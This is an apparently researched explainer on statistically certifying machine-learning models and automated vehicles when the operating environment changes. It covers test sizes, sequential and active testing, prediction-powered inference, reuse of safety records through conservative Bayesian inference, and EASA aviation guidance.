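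| Errors allowed | Cases | Passes if true error is 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| 6 | 234 | 99% | 81% | 44% |

The certifier therefore has to choose two error rates, the limit and a lower rate at which a model ought to pass. If a model with 2% error should pass at least 80% of the time, the smallest suitable test has 234 cases and allows six errors. Giving a model with a true error of 4% the same chance of passing requires roughly 2,700 cases, so the agency may prefer to improve the model first.

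A label-free accuracy estimate is useful at this stage, even though it cannot justify accepting the model. If the estimate is wrong, the agency may choose a test that is too large or that the model is likely to fail, but any certificate it obtains is still valid.

### Stopping early

The certifier can stop testing as soon as the result is settled. In the 234-case test, a model fails at its seventh error, which a model with a 10% error rate reaches after 70 cases on average. Stopping then doesn't change the certifier's or the developer's risk.

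Adding cases after a disappointing result raises the chance of certifying a model that should fail. A certifier might plan on 59 cases, extend the test to 93 after one error, and extend it again to 124 after a second. A model with 5% error would pass any one of these tests alone at most 5% of the time, but with all three chances it passes 9.3% of the time.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let the certifier look at the results after every case. If the limit is a 5% error rate and the certifier hopes for 2%, it could keep a score that starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each error multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The certifier grants the certificate if the score reaches 20.

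For a model exactly at the limit, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Because the score is also never negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. The chance is even smaller for worse models.

A model that makes no errors passes this test after 97 cases, and each error adds about 30. If testing continues until the model passes, a model with a true error of 1% needs 139 cases on average, and one with 2% needs 248. The certifier can also stop and reject the model when the score falls to 0.2. This rule would reject at most 20% of models with 2% error, while a model with 10% error would be rejected after 25 to 40 cases on average. Sequential testing therefore saves the most cases when the model is much better or much worse than expected.

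### When the cases are not a random sample

The arithmetic assumes independent cases drawn at random from the intended use. Road readings are rarely independent, because bad weather or a faulty detector can affect a whole day. If the agency labels ten readings on each of 30 days and finds no errors, treating them as 300 independent cases gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. But if each day's readings are either all correct or all wrong, the agency has only 30 independent cases, and the limit is 9.5%.

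For situations in between, statisticians often divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of readings per day and r is the correlation between errors on the same day. With r at 0.3, the 300 readings count as about 81 independent ones. This is a rough guide, and a test without errors provides no information about r. Taking one reading on each of 59 days is safer than taking hundreds in a single month.

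Labelling only the convenient cases causes a worse problem, because it can leave part of the environment untested. Suppose people can read densities only from daytime video, and 30% of the model's cases occur at night. After 299 daytime cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% by day but still 100% at night, so the limit for the whole road is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100%, or 30.7%. More daytime cases could lower it only to 30%.

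Even a proper random sample gives little information about rare, dangerous conditions. If snow affects 1% of readings, a model that is always wrong in snow and otherwise perfect has an overall error of 1%. It qualifies for a certificate with a 5% error limit, but that certificate is no help to someone driving in snow. The certifier needs a separate limit for snow and should sample snowy days directly, because a random sample would need about 5,900 readings to include 59 snowy ones.

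Setting separate limits for many conditions requires a smaller d for each, so that the chance of any false certificate stays at 5%. The number of cases needed per certificate grows slowly as conditions are added. In the example from Priye and colleagues with a 10% limit and 5% true error, one certificate takes 179 cases, five take 287 each, and five hundred take 600 each. The total still grows quickly, because few cases can be used for more than one condition.

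Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If the developer tunes a rejected model on the test cases, the next attempt needs new cases. Even with new cases each time, a developer who submits ten different models, each with a 5% error rate, has a 39% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% risk of passing such a model equally among ten planned attempts keeps the total risk within 5%, but raises the number of cases to 104 per attempt.

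### Choosing which cases to label

An agency can often guess where the model is likely to fail, and labels from those cases are more informative. Suppose the model is confident about 90% of readings and gets 1% of them wrong. It is unconfident about the other 10% and gets 20% of them wrong, so its overall error is 2.9%. With 100 random labels, the standard error of the estimate is 1.7 percentage points. Taking 69 labels from the confident group and 31 from the unconfident group reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, which would take about 168 random labels.

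The agency must then weight the groups by their true shares, estimating the overall error rate as 0.9 times the rate in the first group plus 0.1 times the rate in the second. Counting errors among the 100 cases without weighting would give about 6.9%, which is too high because the sample contains too many hard cases.

Active testing extends this from two groups to individual cases. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the right answers, and use it to estimate how likely the first model is to be wrong on each unlabelled case. They then pick the next case to label at random, giving likelier errors a higher chance of selection. They weight each result to correct for this, so a case that was three times as likely to be chosen as under uniform random sampling counts about a third as much.

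As long as every case has some chance of selection, the weighted estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is poor. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that any advantage over random sampling must therefore come from lower variance. A poor surrogate can raise the variance, because an error on a case the surrogate predicted to be safe receives a large weight. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate unless computing power is scarce, since the surrogate's predictions would never differ from the tested model's. A group of similar models or a different type of model usually works better.

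Targeted labelling can improve the estimate of the error rate and still give a weaker certificate than random labelling. If the 69 and 31 cases in the example were all correct, the simplest exact method would set a separate limit for each group at 97.5% confidence and combine them into an upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate. A hundred random cases without an error would give a limit of 3.0%. Targeted labelling is most useful when the certifier expects a fair number of errors and wants to know how many, or has to set limits for particular conditions anyway.

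### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A program can sometimes check the model's answers cheaply but imperfectly. For example, software that counts vehicles in video could flag readings where the traffic model seems wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use many such machine labels without trusting them. The estimate is

*share flagged among all cases − (share flagged − share truly wrong) among the human-checked cases.*

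Say the software checks 10,000 random readings and flags 12% of them. People check another 200 and find the model wrong on 20. The software flagged 24 of the 200, including five by mistake, and missed one real error. It therefore overstates the error rate by 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 10%. The 95% margin depends mainly on how much the software and the people disagree:

*1.96 × √(0.0296/200 + 0.1056/10,000) ≈ 0.025.*

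Here 0.0296 is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels, and 0.1056 is the variance of the machine labels. The margin is 2.5 points, compared with 4.2 points for the 200 human labels alone, so adding the machine labels reduces the margin as much as adding about 370 human labels would. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for such evaluations, reports the benefit as the ratio of effective to actual sample size, which is about 2.8 here.

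Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, it needed 189 human labels instead of 449. Detecting deforestation in the Amazon needed 21 instead of 35, and a health-insurance analysis needed 5,569 instead of 6,653. In every application, treating the machine labels as correct gave an interval that missed the true value.

A certifier needs a very accurate checker. If the checker disagrees with people as often as the traffic model is wrong, the variance of the difference is about as large as that of the human labels, and this basic version saves no human labels. For a model with a true error of 2%, the checker would need to be wrong less than 2% of the time.

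*PPI++* (2023) limits how much a poor checker can worsen the estimate by multiplying the machine labels by a number λ, where 0 ignores them and 1 gives the formula above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays right on average for any fixed λ, and a suitable choice makes its variance no larger than with human labels alone. But *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) supplemented 100 to 500 human judgements with a language model's preferences, which correlated weakly with people's, and found only a marginal gain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of human labels, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the machine labels are uninformative.

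The method also requires the human-checked cases to be drawn at random from the same target readings as the rest. The margin above relies on an approximation that fails when disagreements are rare. If the software agreed with people on 59 of 59 cases, the formula would treat it as perfect, although it could still be wrong up to 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions without this approximation, which a certifier should use for small samples.

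### Certifying only some of the answers

A model that fails when tested on all cases might pass when tested only on those it is confident about. Priye and colleagues study certified selective prediction, which lets the model decline the rest. Before drawing the test sample, the certifier must fix the confidence score, the groups that need separate certificates and the order of the thresholds. The procedure for one group is then as follows.

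1. Start at the planned confidence threshold and count the errors among the test cases the model accepts.
2. Apply the binomial rule. If the model fails, it has to decline every case in the group.
3. If it passes, lower the threshold a step and test again on the same cases.
4. Stop at the first failure and certify the last threshold that passed.

The same cases can safely be reused for each threshold because the thresholds are tested in a fixed order. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most d.

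When a model can decline cases, the share it can still handle depends on how good it is. A language model that chose the right software tool 83% of the time could handle 79% of requests when the target was 80% correct, but only 17% when the target was 90%. A comment-moderation model with 89% accuracy could handle 97% of its cases at the 90% target. Declining also makes it harder to decide how many cases to label. If a test needs 29 accepted cases and the model accepts half of all requests, labelling 58 requests will yield enough only 55% of the time.

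Fresh labels cannot always restore a model's performance after a conditional shift. Priye and colleagues simulated such a shift in a request-routing system by turning some of its confident correct answers into errors. At the milder severity, 5%, recalibration gave 91.3% accuracy on the requests the system accepted, but roughly halved the share it accepted, to 51.7%. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs. A certifier who relies on monitoring should therefore require the model's error to be far enough below the limit to allow for shifts too small to detect quickly.

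Another way to use a few hundred labels is to learn where the old model fails. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split the labelled target cases into two parts. They train an audit model on the first part to predict whether the old model is right on a given input. They use the second part to calibrate sets of possible answers by conformal prediction, with larger sets where the audit model predicts mistakes.

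One test used a tumour classifier trained on images from one hospital, with a tenth of the target images coming from another. With 200 labels, ordinary conformal prediction included the right answer for about 90% of all images, but for only 18% of the images on which the old model was usually wrong. One version of the audited method raised that 18% to 75%. With 2,000 labels, it raised the figure from 24% to 88%.

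Much of this improvement came from giving both possible answers. On the unreliable images, the sets contained 1.7 answers on average with 200 labels and 1.9 with 2,000, so they mostly served to flag images for a pathologist to review. That is still useful, since the old model would have given a confident wrong answer. Retraining the classifier on 200 labels covered even more of the unreliable images (86%), but the retrained classifier gave both answers far more often on the other images.

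The method guarantees coverage on average over the target, and one version also guarantees it for groups that the audit model defines. Whether those groups contain the truly unreliable cases depends on the audit model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good one may be hard to train from very few labels.

### Labels for adapting a model

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, studied how much source and target labels each contribute to learning a classifier. When the labels contain little noise, their limit is roughly

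*excess target error ≤ C × the smaller of (v/s)^(1/ρ) and v/t.*

Excess error is the error above that of the best available classifier, v is the VC dimension, s and t are the numbers of source and target labels, and C is a constant. The transfer exponent ρ measures how much larger a small excess error in the source can be in the target. Up to a constant factor, a 1% excess error in the source can mean a 1% excess error in the target when ρ is 1, and 10% when ρ is 2. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that no method can do substantially better than their general limit in the worst case.

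Leaving aside constants and v, a million source labels are worth about 1,000 target labels when ρ is 2, but only 32 when ρ is 4. A large dataset from California can therefore contribute less than a modest survey in Tennessee. Up to constants, the limit depends on the better of the two sets of labels, so a few target labels add little when the source data already do well.

The formula also shows why adapting a model usually takes so much more data than accepting it. If v is 10,000 and the source data are of little use, reaching an excess error of 1% takes on the order of a million target labels, whereas certifying an error of at most 1% takes 299 cases without an error. Adapting takes few labels only when little has to change. A correction with a single adjustable cut-off has a v of about 1, so around 100 labels may be enough, or around 10,000 if the labels are very noisy.

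Relying on source labels assumes that the best classifier in the source is also the best in the target, which a conditional shift can make false. If the best Californian classifier is 5 percentage points worse in Tennessee than the best local one, no number of Californian labels can guarantee an error rate less than 5 points above the local best. Labels from Tennessee do not have this limit.

Unlabelled data cannot, in general, substitute for the missing labels. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) derive limits on learning that apply even when both input distributions are known exactly. If no input is much more common in the target than in the source, target labels speed up learning only when they far outnumber the source labels. But if some target inputs lie where the source has none, source labels may hardly help.

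### With no labels at all

The binomial rule also applies when the certifier has no labelled target cases. When n is 0, (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every p below 100%, so the test supports no error limit below 100%. Any lower limit depends entirely on the assumptions A that connect the target with other evidence, such as a stability estimate for a governing equation or a claim that the relation between inputs and answers is the same in both states.

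A few labelled cases can refute a claim of low error more easily than they can support one. If the model makes no errors on ten random cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is still 26%. But suppose a certificate based only on assumptions claims an error rate of at most 2%, and the model gets two of the first ten cases wrong. The agency then has good reason to withdraw the certificate, because a model that met the claim would make two or more errors in ten cases less than 2% of the time.

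## Reusing a safety record from an earlier environment

Nobody can label the millions of cases needed to verify a very low failure limit, but a vehicle in service produces new cases every day. Suppose an automated vehicle has driven through a winter in one city without a dangerous failure, and its operator now wants a certificate for the summer or a second city.

The winter record is relevant because the vehicle keeps the same software, sensors and brakes in summer, and many faults that could cause a summer crash had a chance to show up in winter. But summer may bring more cyclists and roadworks, and a fault that only they trigger could have stayed hidden. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Part of its software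 had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to store.

In a proven-in-use argument, engineers infer a system's safety from its past operation. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts this evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, accept that a small change can ruin reliability but point out that it rarely does, so the strict rule excludes useful evidence. It is hard to determine how much weight to give the earlier record.

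### The least favourable belief

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. When the evidence is a record without failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. To avoid inventing those details, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

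Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what this gives for one environment. The assessor believes with probability θ that the vehicle's failure rate per mile is no higher than a design goal ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less demanding limit p. After n miles without a failure, the lowest confidence is

*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].*

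The least favourable prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. It puts a weight of θ at ε, where a good vehicle is most likely to have failed by now, and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable vehicle is most likely to have passed the test.

For example, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. If that rate is the limit and the goal is 100 times lower, an assessor might start with 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the goal. After 69 million miles without a death, the good vehicle's weight falls only from 0.9 to about 0.893, while the bad one's falls from 0.1 to about 0.047. The confidence is then 0.893 divided by the sum of the two weights, 0.940, or 95%.

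The zero-failure rule would require 275 million miles. Its 95% confidence means that it would pass a vehicle that exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time, whereas the 95% here is the probability that the vehicle meets the limit, given the assessor's prior beliefs. The reduction in miles comes entirely from those beliefs. If the assessor had only 10% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, the vehicle would need to drive 476 million miles.

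### From one city to another

Zhao and colleagues then move the vehicle to a second city, City B, where the assessor has no separate confidence that it meets the goal. The only link to City A is the assessor's belief, held with probability φ, that the vehicle's failure rate is no higher in City B, perhaps because the roads or weather there are less stressful.

If φ is 1, the 69 million miles from City A count in full, and City B needs no testing. With φ at 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. The least favourable prior now has three points:

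- Weight 0.89: the vehicle just meets the goal in both cities.
- Weight 0.10: it is just above the limit in both.
- Weight 0.01: it is as safe as physically possible in City A and just above the limit in City B.

The City A record makes it less likely that the vehicle is unsafe in both cities, because such a vehicle would probably have killed someone by now. Only miles driven in City B can reduce the chance that it is unsafe there alone.

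At a φ of 0.8, the requirement rises to around 170 million miles, more than the 69 million that were enough for City A alone. It is higher because the assessor of City A started with 90% confidence that the vehicle met a demanding goal, while the stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence for City B.

As the record in City A grows, the requirement for City B first falls and then rises without limit. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A spotless record fits best with the vehicle being nearly perfect in City A, and the prior's most damaging point also has the vehicle nearly perfect there.

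### A winter record and a summer certificate

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a change of season. They count scenarios, meaning short sequences of traffic events, instead of miles. The unknowns are the vehicle's failure probability per scenario in winter, X_A, and in summer, X_B. The assessor believes that

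- X_A is at most 0.0001, with probability 0.8;
- X_B is at most 0.0001, with probability 0.8;
- X_B is no higher than X_A, with probability 0.9.

The claim is that X_B is at most 0.001. For any joint prior, the calculation multiplies the weight of each pair of failure probabilities by the chance that the pair would produce the clean record, (1 − X_A)^(winter scenarios) × (1 − X_B)^(summer scenarios). The confidence is the share of the resulting total weight that falls on pairs where the claim is true. An optimisation finds the lowest confidence among all priors that satisfy the three beliefs.

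The paper reports that with 200 summer scenarios, the lowest confidence is 0.844 without a winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 winter scenarios. It concludes that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that the gain levels off as the winter record grows.

The first of these figures is too high, as one prior is enough to show:

| Weight | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
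|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | just above 0.001 |

This prior satisfies all three beliefs, since summer is worse than winter only in the last row. The chance of 200 clean summer scenarios is 0.980 at a failure probability of 0.0001 and 0.819 at 0.001, so the confidence is 0.784 divided by 0.948, or 0.827. The lowest possible confidence therefore can't be 0.844. The one-environment formula also gives 0.827 for these values, so 0.827 is the exact minimum.

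Salako and colleagues had already published the exact formula for these beliefs when there is a winter record. The formula gives the following values with 200 summer scenarios, if the winter failure probability can be as low as zero.

| Winter scenarios without failure | Lowest confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 500 | 0.832 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 |
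| 5,000 | 0.835 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |

The 1,000 winter scenarios raise the confidence by two percentage points, not the reported five and a half. They are worth about 160 summer scenarios, so the reported figure of 120 is the right order of magnitude, but the reported confidences are best treated as illustrative. Beyond about 2,200 winter scenarios, the gain shrinks rather than levelling off. With 10,000 winter scenarios, the assessor has less confidence than from the summer scenarios alone.

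The dip after a single winter scenario has a different cause. The three beliefs allow a tenth of the weight to go to the possibility that the vehicle always fails in winter but is excellent in summer. One winter success rules that possibility out, which removes some of the support for the summer claim.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior under which a vehicle that is superb in winter must fall just short of adequate in summer. Experience rarely supports such a belief, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule it out. They suggest looking for evidence not yet included in those beliefs, such as evidence that summer is probably no worse than winter, however good the vehicle is in winter. They tried a version of this that applies separately to three ranges of winter failure probability. It required less new testing when the earlier record was long, but the reversal remained.

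Their results also show when the belief in "no worse" is too weak to matter. In the example, the assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle meets the goal in each season. If the assessor's confidence that summer is no worse than winter were 80% or less, no winter record, however long, would raise the bound above 0.827.

### What could justify "no worse"

In the 2026 example, the 90% belief is based on adverse scenarios, such as rain in poor light, being less common in summer (9% of driving) than in winter (14%). No formula derives the 90% from these two percentages, and they support the belief only under an assumption about how the vehicle behaves within each type of scenario.

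Salako and colleagues state that assumption for stress tests. A vehicle's overall failure probability is the sum, over all scenario types, of each type's frequency multiplied by the vehicle's failure probability in that type. If the failure probability in each type stays the same and the new environment has fewer of the hard types, the total cannot rise. Suppose the vehicle fails in 0.2% of adverse scenarios and 0.01% of the rest, which gives an overall failure probability of 0.037% in winter and 0.027% in summer. If summer's adverse scenarios are harder, perhaps because they involve more cyclists, a rise from 0.2% to about 0.31% in their failure probability would make summer as risky as winter. This is another case of conditional shift, and it would not show up in weather statistics.

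*CUBICS* (2026) uses a separate failure probability for each situation when assessing safety-relevant vehicle components. Doing the same here would make the assumption easier to check, and the assessor could reweight the probabilities by how often each situation occurs in summer. However, each situation would need its own evidence, and dangerous situations are often rare.

Salako and colleagues recommend setting φ through prudent use of history, such as how often similar changes made things worse. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard. By the zero-failure rule, an assessor would need 29 comparable moves, none of which made things worse, to show with 95% confidence that judgements that a move is no worse are wrong at most 10% of the time. Few operators have made that many moves, and fewer have measured failure rates well enough to know whether each move made things worse.

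A mistaken belief is hard to detect afterwards. If φ is 1, the assessor requires no miles in City B, so nothing could contradict the belief before the certificate is issued. Even the 19 million miles required when φ is 0.99 are a weak check. If the true death rate in City B were twice the limit, the vehicle would still have about a 66% chance of driving them without a death.

Measuring how much the two environments differ doesn't establish whether the safety record can be reused either. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares a set of test scenarios with the conditions a vehicle will meet. It sorts both into 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, and calculates the total variation distance between the two distributions. Because the real frequencies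 are uncertain, it reports a range of distances instead of one number.

In their example, the distance is only 0.001 to 0.005, although the test set deliberately includes too many difficult scenarios. The distances grow with the weight of the prior estimate almost exactly as they would if the target frequencies came from the test set's 1,600 scenarios. At one setting, the estimate would be 1,600 parts test set to 10 parts prior belief, which would shrink any real difference by a factor of 161. A certifier should estimate the target frequencies from separate data, such as traffic counts and weather records.

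Even a sound distance between the winter and summer mixes doesn't show which season is easier. It also gives a poor bound on rare failures. The distance is at least 0.05, because the share of adverse scenarios differs by five percentage points. Adding it to the winter failure probability, as in the bound for the tool that flags machine-written text, gives an upper bound of at least 5% on the summer failure probability, which is fifty times the limit.

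### What the operating record must contain

To count failures, an assessor must be able to identify them in the log. Developers often publish disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over, and these usually become rarer as a vehicle improves. Zhao and colleagues warn against using disengagements to measure safety. Drivers sometimes intervene without need and sometimes miss a danger that, by luck, causes no harm. As a vehicle gets better, its driver may also trust it more and intervene less often when intervention is needed.

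The type of failure can matter as much as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or overrides it. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as it has had no failures, a log that omits the failure type supports the same conclusion as one that records it.

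After one failure, a log that records the type of failure can lead to a very different conclusion from one that records only the count. Suppose the assessor can justify only a tiny minimum for the monitor's total failure rate. One prior consistent with this is that a good monitor's only failures are very rare missed dangers. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, no such monitor could have produced it, so the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's assumptions drops to zero, and no amount of further clean operation restores it. If the log records only "one failure", a finite amount of clean operation can restore confidence. The less detailed log therefore gives the more optimistic answer, even though the method is meant to be conservative. Justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure prevents the permanent drop to zero.

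It is hard to tell whether an override was a false alarm. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, or it may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can use data recorded just before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but the answer depends on the analysts' model of how other road users would have reacted. The log should also record the software version and the driving conditions. The conditions are needed to work out what share of the winter record comes from adverse conditions.

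### Failure rates too low to test

According to Strigini (2021), the 275 million miles needed to match human drivers would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Bishop and colleagues describe a stricter target for aviation of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or some 340,000 years of flight by a single aircraft.

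Prior confidence reduces these numbers but can't replace the missing evidence. In the one-environment theorem, testing never supports a limit stricter than the design goal ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. Any remaining doubt about the prior argument also dominates the result. In an example from Strigini (2025), the estimated probability of a mishap is one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true probability is one in a hundred, the overall probability is about one in a thousand.

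A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in the same design goal as before and wants to show a death rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles. This takes about 186 million miles if no one dies, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that it takes 3.88 billion if there is one death. Their least favourable prior then gives a vehicle that meets the design goal a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which would make even one death extremely unlikely.

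All these figures assume that failures in different miles are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. If failures cluster, an unreliable vehicle can also go long stretches without failing. They show that failure-free operation may eventually lower an assessor's confidence if it was too low at the start. In some cases, a record with no failures supports a reliability claim less well than a record with some failures.

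### Earning wider use in stages

An operator can start by asking for evidence that a system will be safe for a short period, which is much less demanding than a lifetime failure rate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains this using aircraft. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime but only about a thousand before certification, far too few to predict the rest. However, the first decision only has to cover about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, the longer record can support a decision to fly a larger fleet for the next six.

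Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and work out how far each step can go. The assessor needs some prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Say this is 90%, and the operator wants to run the fleet for five times as much driving as it has already completed safely. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a single failure rate, low enough for the system to have a fair chance of surviving so far but high enough for it to fail later. Here, that is a rate with a 69% chance of surviving the past record and an 11% chance of surviving six times as much. The probability of no mishap in the next period is then at least

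*(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.11) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94.*

This holds for a record of any length, because only the ratio of future to past operation matters. A growing fleet uses up its allowance in less calendar time. If vehicles enter service at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so six times as much driving takes about 2.45 times as long. The table shows the prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap.

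| Future driving ÷ past driving | Future time ÷ past time, steadily growing fleet | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 95% |

The record helps most when the next step is short compared with past operation. If the step is 100 times as long as past operation, the assessor needs almost as much confidence beforehand as the operator wants afterwards.

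The operator can use the calculation to plan fleet growth. In one example, five vehicles run for two years, and the factory then starts adding ten a month. At that point, the period over which the operator can be 95% confident of no mishap drops to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps this period above 15 months.

Bootstrapping works best for a system like a heavy truck in a mine, which operates in a simple environment and may have a safety system simple enough to be free of faults. A car for the general public is too complex for anyone to be very confident that it has no faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest aiming instead for confidence that the failure rate is below a very small bound. This works as an approximation while the fleet has driven little.

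The method also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record for winter. Expanding the fleet often breaks this assumption, because a handful of test vehicles cannot cover all the regions where a large fleet will drive. Before expanding into each new region, the operator has to defend a "no worse" belief or collect a new record there. Regulators who authorise vehicles in stages face the same choice. If a design fault in the system causes a mishap, the system can no longer be assumed to be possibly free of such faults, and the calculation no longer supports operating it.

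## How regulators and standards bodies handle a new environment

Most regulators ask the applicant to describe where the system will operate and to show that the data used to develop the model represent those conditions. They rarely use the formulas from the earlier sections. An applicant with no data from the new environment can't show that its data are representative, so it must collect some there, narrow the stated operating conditions or accept tighter controls.

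### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is a statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. It resembles an operating envelope, but the developer writes it as a requirement, often before there is a model to test.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has one of the most detailed ways of defining an operating environment. Its March 2024 concept paper separates the operational domain of the whole system, which covers conditions such as geography and weather, from the operational design domain of the part that contains the model. The operational design domain is more detailed, and for a camera system it might also include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

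The permitted range of one condition can depend on another. For example, a runway detector might need 2 km of visibility by day but 5 km at night. Listing the permitted visibilities and times of day separately would wrongly allow a night landing with 2 km of visibility.

The design domain can also be narrower than the operational domain, if the model performs well enough in only some of the conditions. EASA expects applicants to revise the design domain as they develop the model, and suggests that they could stop revising it once the model meets its performance requirements. This is sensible during development, but an applicant who removes fog from the domain because the model failed the final test in fog needs fresh cases to test the model in the narrower domain.

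EASA wants subject experts to review whether the list of conditions is correct and complete. The approach depends on that review because data can represent every listed condition and still miss one that matters. For example, a Californian traffic model could appear to cover Tennessee if nobody lists the share of trucks as a condition.

### Data that represent the domain

Applicants following EASA's guidance collect data to fit the domain and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. They then check that the sets are complete, meaning that the data cover every part of the domain, and representative, meaning that cases occur in the right proportions and were drawn independently.

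EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. Ten conditions with five bands each would give nearly 9.8 million boxes. Most would be empty in any realistic data set, so somebody has to decide which empty boxes matter.

For simple conditions, the applicant can check the proportions with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in the data with those expected. Suppose 30% of flights in the new region will be at night, but only 40 of 200 test flights (20%) are. A mismatch this large would occur by chance about two times in a thousand, so the applicant should reject the data set. With 4 night flights out of 20, the proportion is the same but the mismatch is not statistically significant (p = 0.33), so a data set can pass only because it is small.

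The applicant also has to know the 30% frequency, and EASA acknowledges that getting reliable information about such frequencies is one of the main difficulties. Drawing on the MLEAP research project, EASA concludes that completeness has to be judged case by case, usually with extensive expert work.

Images are harder still, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA describes a program that estimates how likely a data set is to come from inside the domain. The program needs no labels, so testing it takes little work, but it can miss a conditional shift, as can any check on inputs alone.

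EASA also allows applicants to fill gaps with altered copies of real data or with synthetic data. These may improve a model, but their value as test evidence depends on how closely the simulator resembles the new environment, and there are few measurements from that environment to check it against.

Gariel and colleagues, who write from a developer's perspective, would prefer an independent party to collect the certification data. They want the data to match real-world proportions and also to include unusual cases at the edges of the domain, but these aims conflict. As with targeted labelling, a test set with too many hard cases overstates the error unless the certifier reweights the results. Their framework also allows separate error limits for particular conditions, which avoids this problem.

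### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and it is still writing the rules that will follow them. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it. Models would not be allowed to keep learning in service. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation regulations.

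In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until August 12. It extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

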